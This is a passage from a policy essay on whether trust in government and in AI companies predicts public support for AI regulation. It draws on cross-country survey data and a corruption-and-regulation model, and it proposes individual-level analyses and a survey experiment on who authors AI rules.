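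In their model, people either acquire civic values or don't, and some then start businesses. Uncivic owners profit at other people's expense, for instance by polluting a river or selling unsafe goods, while civic owners do no harm. Voters decide whether the state should restrict who can open a business, knowing that uncivic officials will demand bribes. Where most people are civic, voters see little need for restrictions. Where few are, voters put up with the bribes because unrestrained businesses would be worse. Heavy regulation and corruption then make civic behaviour less rewarding, so people keep distrusting each other. A country can therefore get stuck with either high trust and few rules or low trust and many rules.

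A simpler calculation than theirs shows when this reasoning works. Suppose a share d of business owners and the same share of officials are dishonest. Each dishonest owner does harm h, and rules prevent a proportion p of it. Rules also have a fixed cost c, and dishonest officials add bribes worth k each. Rules are worth having if:

d × p × h > c + d × k, which is the same as d × (p × h − k) > c

More dishonesty strengthens the case for rules if the harm they prevent (p × h) is greater than the bribes (k). If the bribes are greater, rules are never worth having. For example, when h is 10, k is 2 and c is 1, rules that prevent half of the harm are worthwhile once a third of people are dishonest, but rules that prevent a tenth of it are never worthwhile.

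Support for AI safety rules therefore depends a lot on whether people think their regulator is competent. Someone who distrusts AI companies but doubts that any official could test a model might reasonably expect a new AI agency to be another office that takes bribes.

Aghion and colleagues found that countries with lower trust regulated more heavily, using measures such as the number of steps needed to open a business. In surveys of individuals, they also found that people who distrusted others tended to favour more state control of the economy. They also studied how beliefs changed in formerly communist countries. This is substantial evidence, but something else, such as a history of bad business practices, could cause both distrust and regulation.

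Their main measure of trust was whether respondents thought most people could be trusted. In AI policy, the companies are often foreign and the regulator is domestic, so people can trust one and distrust the other. More than 90% of Nigerians in the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public interest, but most Nigerians distrust their election commission. Both theories imply that people who trust the companies and distrust the state will want few rules.

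The table shows Pew's figures on trust in one's own country alongside two measures of attitudes to regulation, for eight countries that appear in all three surveys.

| % of respondents | Trust own country to regulate AI (Pew) | Think current AI rules are adequate (University of Melbourne and KPMG) | Chose regulation over innovation (Google and Ipsos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89 | 73 | 54 |
| South Africa | 64 | 52 | 53 |
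| South Korea | 55 | 37 | 30 |
| Mexico | 50 | 45 | 34 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 70 | 29 |
| United States | 44 | 29 | 44 |
| Brazil | 36 | 54 | 38 |
| Argentina | 33 | 39 | 32 |

People in countries with more trust in the state were more likely to choose regulation, with a correlation of 0.70. This counts against the idea that distrust of the state raises demand for rules, which would make the last column highest in Argentina and Brazil. But the result depends a good deal on India. Without India the correlation is 0.45, which chance could easily produce among seven countries.

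The two measures of attitudes to regulation are also inconsistent with each other. People who think the current rules are inadequate should be more supportive of regulation, so the last two columns should be negatively correlated, but their correlation is weakly positive (0.26). At least one must be a poor measure of demand for AI rules, and possibly both are.

The results for Finland and India, at the two ends of the University of Melbourne and KPMG ranking, fit both theories poorly. Finns are among the most trusting people, so Aghion and colleagues' model would predict little demand for rules, but 86% of Finns said that AI regulation was needed. Indians have great confidence in their government, so the common-sense view would predict high demand, but only 48% agreed. If the question was reversed, acquiescence might explain part of the Indian figure, but it wouldn't explain the Finnish one.

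The United States fits Aghion and colleagues' argument better. In the 30-country AI Monitor, Americans were the least likely to trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. Yet in an American survey cited by Stanford HAI, 41% feared that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, and 27% feared it would go too far.

Distrust of companies may matter more than distrust of government in whether people find current rules inadequate. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 55% of people in emerging economies thought current rules were adequate, compared with 37% in advanced economies. The gap was similar for confidence in big technology companies (84% against 64%) but much smaller for confidence in government (65% against 58%). Concern about AI's risks can't explain the difference in views of the rules, since it was almost identical in the two groups (78% and 79%). But these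 are averages across groups of countries, so they can't show whether the people who distrust the companies are the ones who find the rules inadequate.

Culture is another possible explanation. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a study that found people were more likely to want strong oversight in countries with high "uncertainty avoidance", meaning discomfort with unpredictable situations. Its examples are Poland, France and Italy, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds in Africa or South Asia.

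Data on individuals would test the two theories much better than country averages. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analyses individuals' support for regulation in several countries, including Brazil, China, India and South Africa, and adjusts for age, education, income and views of AI's risks. Among otherwise similar people, Americans' support for regulation was about a tenth of a point lower than Brazilians' on the study's scale. That small gap suggests that nationality matters less than the country rankings imply, but it doesn't show which theory is right, because many people in both countries distrust the state.

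Gillespie's team, from the University of Melbourne and KPMG, also analysed individual responses, but to explain trust in AI rather than demand for rules. People who thought the rules were adequate and had confidence in the organisations using AI trusted it much more. The team concludes that good institutions build trust. The influence could also run the other way, because people who like AI may assume it is properly regulated.

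The same survey contains what a proper test would need, since it asked each respondent about confidence in government, confidence in technology companies and the need for regulation. An analyst could estimate, within each country:

support for rules = a + b × distrust of companies + c × distrust of government + f × (distrust of companies × distrust of government) + controls

If the common-sense view is right, c should be negative. If Aghion and colleagues' argument carries over to AI, b should be positive, and so should b + f, because people who distrust the companies would still want rules when they also distrust the government. The analyst would have to correct for acquiescence, which could distort all three answers.

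### Experiments on who makes the rules

To learn whether people would change their minds if someone else wrote the rules, pollsters would need to run an experiment in which they describe the same rule to everyone but randomly vary who they say wrote it. Even a good analysis of existing answers couldn't show this.

The closest African evidence on local control is the HealthMax experiment, in which educated respondents in five countries rated a health data project about five points higher when a local organisation ran it. This suggests that local control raises support a little. But the project collected data rather than making rules, and people might feel more strongly about a law than about a data collector. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which described AI risk in terms of catastrophic and everyday harms, covered only the United States and Britain.

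A survey could directly test whether people see AI safety as a foreign agenda by asking about a single rule, such as a requirement that companies let independent experts test powerful AI systems before release. Interviewers would tell one group that their own government had proposed the rule, another that the African Union or a similar regional body had, and a third that the United States had. Within each group, they could tell a random half that the rule was meant to prevent scams and job losses, and the other half that it was meant to stop AI from escaping human control. If people do see AI safety as a foreign agenda, hearing that the United States proposed the rule should reduce support, and most when the stated danger is loss of control.

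Such an experiment would be cheap to add to an already planned survey. By the usual formula, about 390 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two versions. Interviewers can randomise within each neighbourhood, so clustering reduces precision only slightly, and one Afrobarometer survey of 1,200 people could compare three authors. Comparing the two descriptions of the risk separately for each author would need a sample several times larger.
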